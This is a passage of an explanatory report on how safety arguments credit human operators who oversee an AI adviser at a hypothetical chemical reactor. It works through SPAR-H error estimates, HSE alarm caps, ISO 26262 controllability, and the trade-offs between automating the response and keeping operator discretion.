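The total is about 0.20, so a is 0.8 and the unprevented share rises to about 23%. If time and stress were normal, the error probability would be 0.011 and the unprevented share about 4.5%.

Simple multiplication breaks down when several conditions are bad. If the display were also poor, with a multiplier of 10, the error probability for diagnosis would be 2, which is impossible. For three or more adverse factors, SPAR-H uses a correction, where B is the basic probability and M is the product of the multipliers:

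corrected probability = B × M ÷ (B × (M − 1) + 1) = 2 ÷ 2.99 = 0.67

The fourth step keeps analysts from overstating how much a second person reduces the chance of failure. Suppose a supervisor would also fail to respond 20% of the time. If the two were independent, both would fail in 4% of events. But if they work in the same room and see the same screens, the analyst might rate their dependence as high. SPAR-H then replaces the supervisor's failure probability P with (1 + P) ÷ 2, which is 0.6, and the chance that both fail becomes 12%.

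### The cap in process safety

Chemical plant regulators limit how much reliability a safety argument may claim for an operator's response to an alarm. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that this response fails in a well-designed system, which is also the value used for the reactor operator. It says 0.01 may be achievable at best, where a plant takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and monitors the results.

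A plant may count an ordinary safety alarm, including the operator's response, as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. If it claims a larger reduction, it has to treat the whole function as a safety instrumented system, the category that covers automatic shutdown systems. The operator can still be part of the system, but everything in it has to meet stricter requirements.

By this rule, the reactor's safety case has a problem. Its claim that only 5% of dangerous events end in an explosion is a reduction by a factor of 20, so the AI system, the display, the operator and the valve would all come under the stricter rules. HSE cites industry guidance on what such alarms need:

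- The alarm system is independent of the process control system, unless that system is also designated as safety-related.
- Each alarm has a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and operators have trained in it.
- The alarm is easy to distinguish, has the highest priority and stays in view while it is active.
- The plant states the operator workload and performance it is claiming, and verifies them.

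The second requirement would be hard for an AI adviser to meet. The adviser's advantage over an ordinary alarm is that it can recommend different actions for different faults, but this means operators cannot practise one fixed response. Operators might respond more reliably if the plant limited the adviser to two or three possible instructions.

The cap limits how low a failure probability can be claimed for a plant, but it does not show that the plant achieves that probability. A failure probability of 0.1 would have been far too optimistic for European pilots who received climb and descend advisories.

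The rules also leave a lot to judgement. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, observed that the industry standard, IEC 61511, mentions human factors but gives little or no guidance on including them in the calculation. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, a presentation based on a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners, reports that some companies give alarms no credit while others allow a factor of up to 100.

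### Controllability in road vehicles

Carmakers give credit to drivers through ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. As Becker, Brewer and colleagues, in *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, explain, analysts rate each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to the situation, and its controllability, which is how likely people are to avoid harm by reacting in time. The three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, from level A to level D. These are the levels for a hazard with the highest severity and exposure:

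| Controllability class | People able to avoid harm | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | D, the strictest |

The more an analyst trusts drivers to respond, the less the standard requires of the equipment. For less common situations, it can require nothing beyond ordinary quality management. Suppose that adaptive cruise control fails to slow a car enough on a tight exit ramp. Even if the collision could be in the highest severity class, ordinary quality management is enough when the situation is rare and the analyst assumes that nearly all drivers would brake. But if drivers have stopped paying attention because cruise control usually works, fewer may brake than the analyst assumed, and the equipment may not be reliable enough to compensate.

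Protean Electric's *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) criticises the standard for not making clear how to build the evidence for a controllability rating. An annex accepts 20 test runs without a failure as support for C2, but by the sample-size formula these support a success rate of only about 86% with 95% confidence, slightly below the 90% that defines the class. C1 would need 299 successful runs, which few manufacturers could afford for every hazard.

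For cars that steer and control their speed but need a driver to monitor them, Becker and colleagues analyse fully engaged drivers separately from those who are not fully engaged and cannot take over safely at once. They call this distinction crucial to the safety analysis because people find it hard to stay engaged when they only have to watch. The reactor's operators have a similar job, so the plant should hold some drills after several uneventful hours.

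### Giving no credit

The simplest policy is to assume that nobody responds, and require other safeguards to make the system safe enough on their own. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some practitioners do this because human behaviour is inherently unreliable. The analyst then doesn't have to defend a response rate, and the plant's owners cannot use an optimistic one to justify cheaper equipment.

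The main weakness of giving human response no credit is that many systems have no other safeguard. If only an operator can stop a reactor, giving no credit means closing the plant, even though operators prevent most explosions. The policy also gives managers no reason to improve training, because the safety case would stay the same if the response rate rose from 50% to 95%.

Giving no credit for human response is also less cautious than it seems, because it assumes that people do nothing when they can also cause accidents. The safety argument still has to include operators as a possible cause, even if it doesn't count them as a safeguard. According to the Health and Safety Laboratory, a plant may not claim that its basic control system, including operator actions, starts dangerous events less often than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years.

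For a new AI system whose overseers nobody has tested, no credit is a reasonable starting point. It becomes wasteful once good measurements exist.

### Crediting the measured rate

Alternatively, a safety argument can give people as much credit as the evidence supports. For the reactor, it would use the lower end of the confidence range for dangerous events, subject to the industry's cap.

Critics can object that the numbers are too uncertain to use. The SPAR-H estimate for the reactor ranged from 4.5% to 23% depending on how the analyst rated time and stress, and two competent analysts could disagree about both. HSE warns that such methods need expert users and are subject to user error. The NRC paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how its newer method adjusts error probabilities for working conditions.

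The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, but the uncertainty remains if the figure is left out. The plant's original safety case gave no probability of operator error, which had the same effect as setting it to zero. Any value in the SPAR-H range would have been more realistic.

An uncertain estimate can also be enough for a decision. Suppose the plant may operate only if fewer than 10% of dangerous events end in an explosion. The range of 4.5% to 23% spans that limit, so the plant has not been shown to be safe enough, and its managers should measure how operators respond under time pressure. If the limit were 30%, the whole range would be below it and the disagreement would not affect the decision.

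This reply works only if the range reflects the real uncertainty. Multipliers from nuclear control rooms may not apply to people who check an AI system's reasoning, and an analyst could choose ratings that produce a convenient answer. Human reliability analysis is therefore most useful for finding weak points and planning drills. Once a plant has run enough realistic trials, their results should replace the estimate.

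### Automating the response

If operators so often fail to act on correct advice, the plant could let the AI system open the valve itself. The unprevented share would then be 1 − q, or 5%, compared with 13% when the operator decides. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, keeping the operator in charge is better only if:

q < b ÷ (1 − a + b) = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75

An AI system that is right more than 75% of the time would therefore do better without this operator. However, this calculation assumes that a wrong action is no worse than doing nothing, and cutting the feed at the wrong moment might release toxic gas. The operator would be worth keeping if acting on wrong advice did more than about six times as much harm as an ordinary unprevented event (0.095 ÷ 0.015 = 6.3), because the harm avoided by catching errors would then outweigh the harm caused by missing correct advice.

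The result also depends on knowing q for dangerous events, which are rare. If a plant automates the response based on an untested figure of 95%, its safety argument still rests on an unsupported assumption, now about the AI system instead of the operator. In aircraft, most of the gain from automation also depended on crews leaving the autopilot engaged.

A simpler automatic safeguard may avoid some of these problems. Suppose the plant keeps the operator but adds a switch that starts cooling if the temperature passes a fixed limit, and the switch fails 10% of the time. If its failures are independent of the others, the share of events not prevented falls from 13% to 1.3%. HSE stresses that such protection must be sufficiently independent of the control system. If the switch used the same faulty sensor as the AI system, it would fail in some of the events where it is most needed.

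### Keeping human discretion

People sometimes make up for a system's mistake by refusing its advice, and other refusals do no harm, such as many of those during parallel approaches. A rule that removed all discretion would prevent the useful refusals along with the harmful ones.

But discretion can do more harm than good when the advice is usually right. In the reactor case, there are 19 pieces of correct advice for every wrong one, so if operators become one percentage point less likely to act on correct advice, they have to catch 19 percentage points more of the wrong advice to make up for it. An operator who catches 30% of wrong advice does better than one who follows everything only if they refuse, or fail to carry out, less than 1.6% of correct advice. Gaube and colleagues also warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases.

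The strongest argument for discretion concerns events the designers did not foresee. Suppose that in unfamiliar events the AI system is right only 20% of the time, while operators catch 80% of its errors and still act on 90% of its correct advice. If the operator decides, 18% of those events end in an explosion, compared with 80% if the response is automatic. Letting the operator decide would then be safer overall if more than about 11% of dangerous events were unfamiliar. Nobody at the plant can measure that share in advance, so people can reasonably disagree about it.

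The plant can reduce the harm from mistaken refusals by limiting when operators may refuse. It could start cooling automatically and let the operator stop it only if a separate thermometer contradicts the AI system, much as pilots may depart from an advisory to avoid the ground or a stall. It should also record every refusal and find out afterwards whether the advice was right. Otherwise staff will remember the dramatic cases in which a refusal prevented harm, but the plant will have no count of the times an operator stopped the cooling when the reactor needed it.
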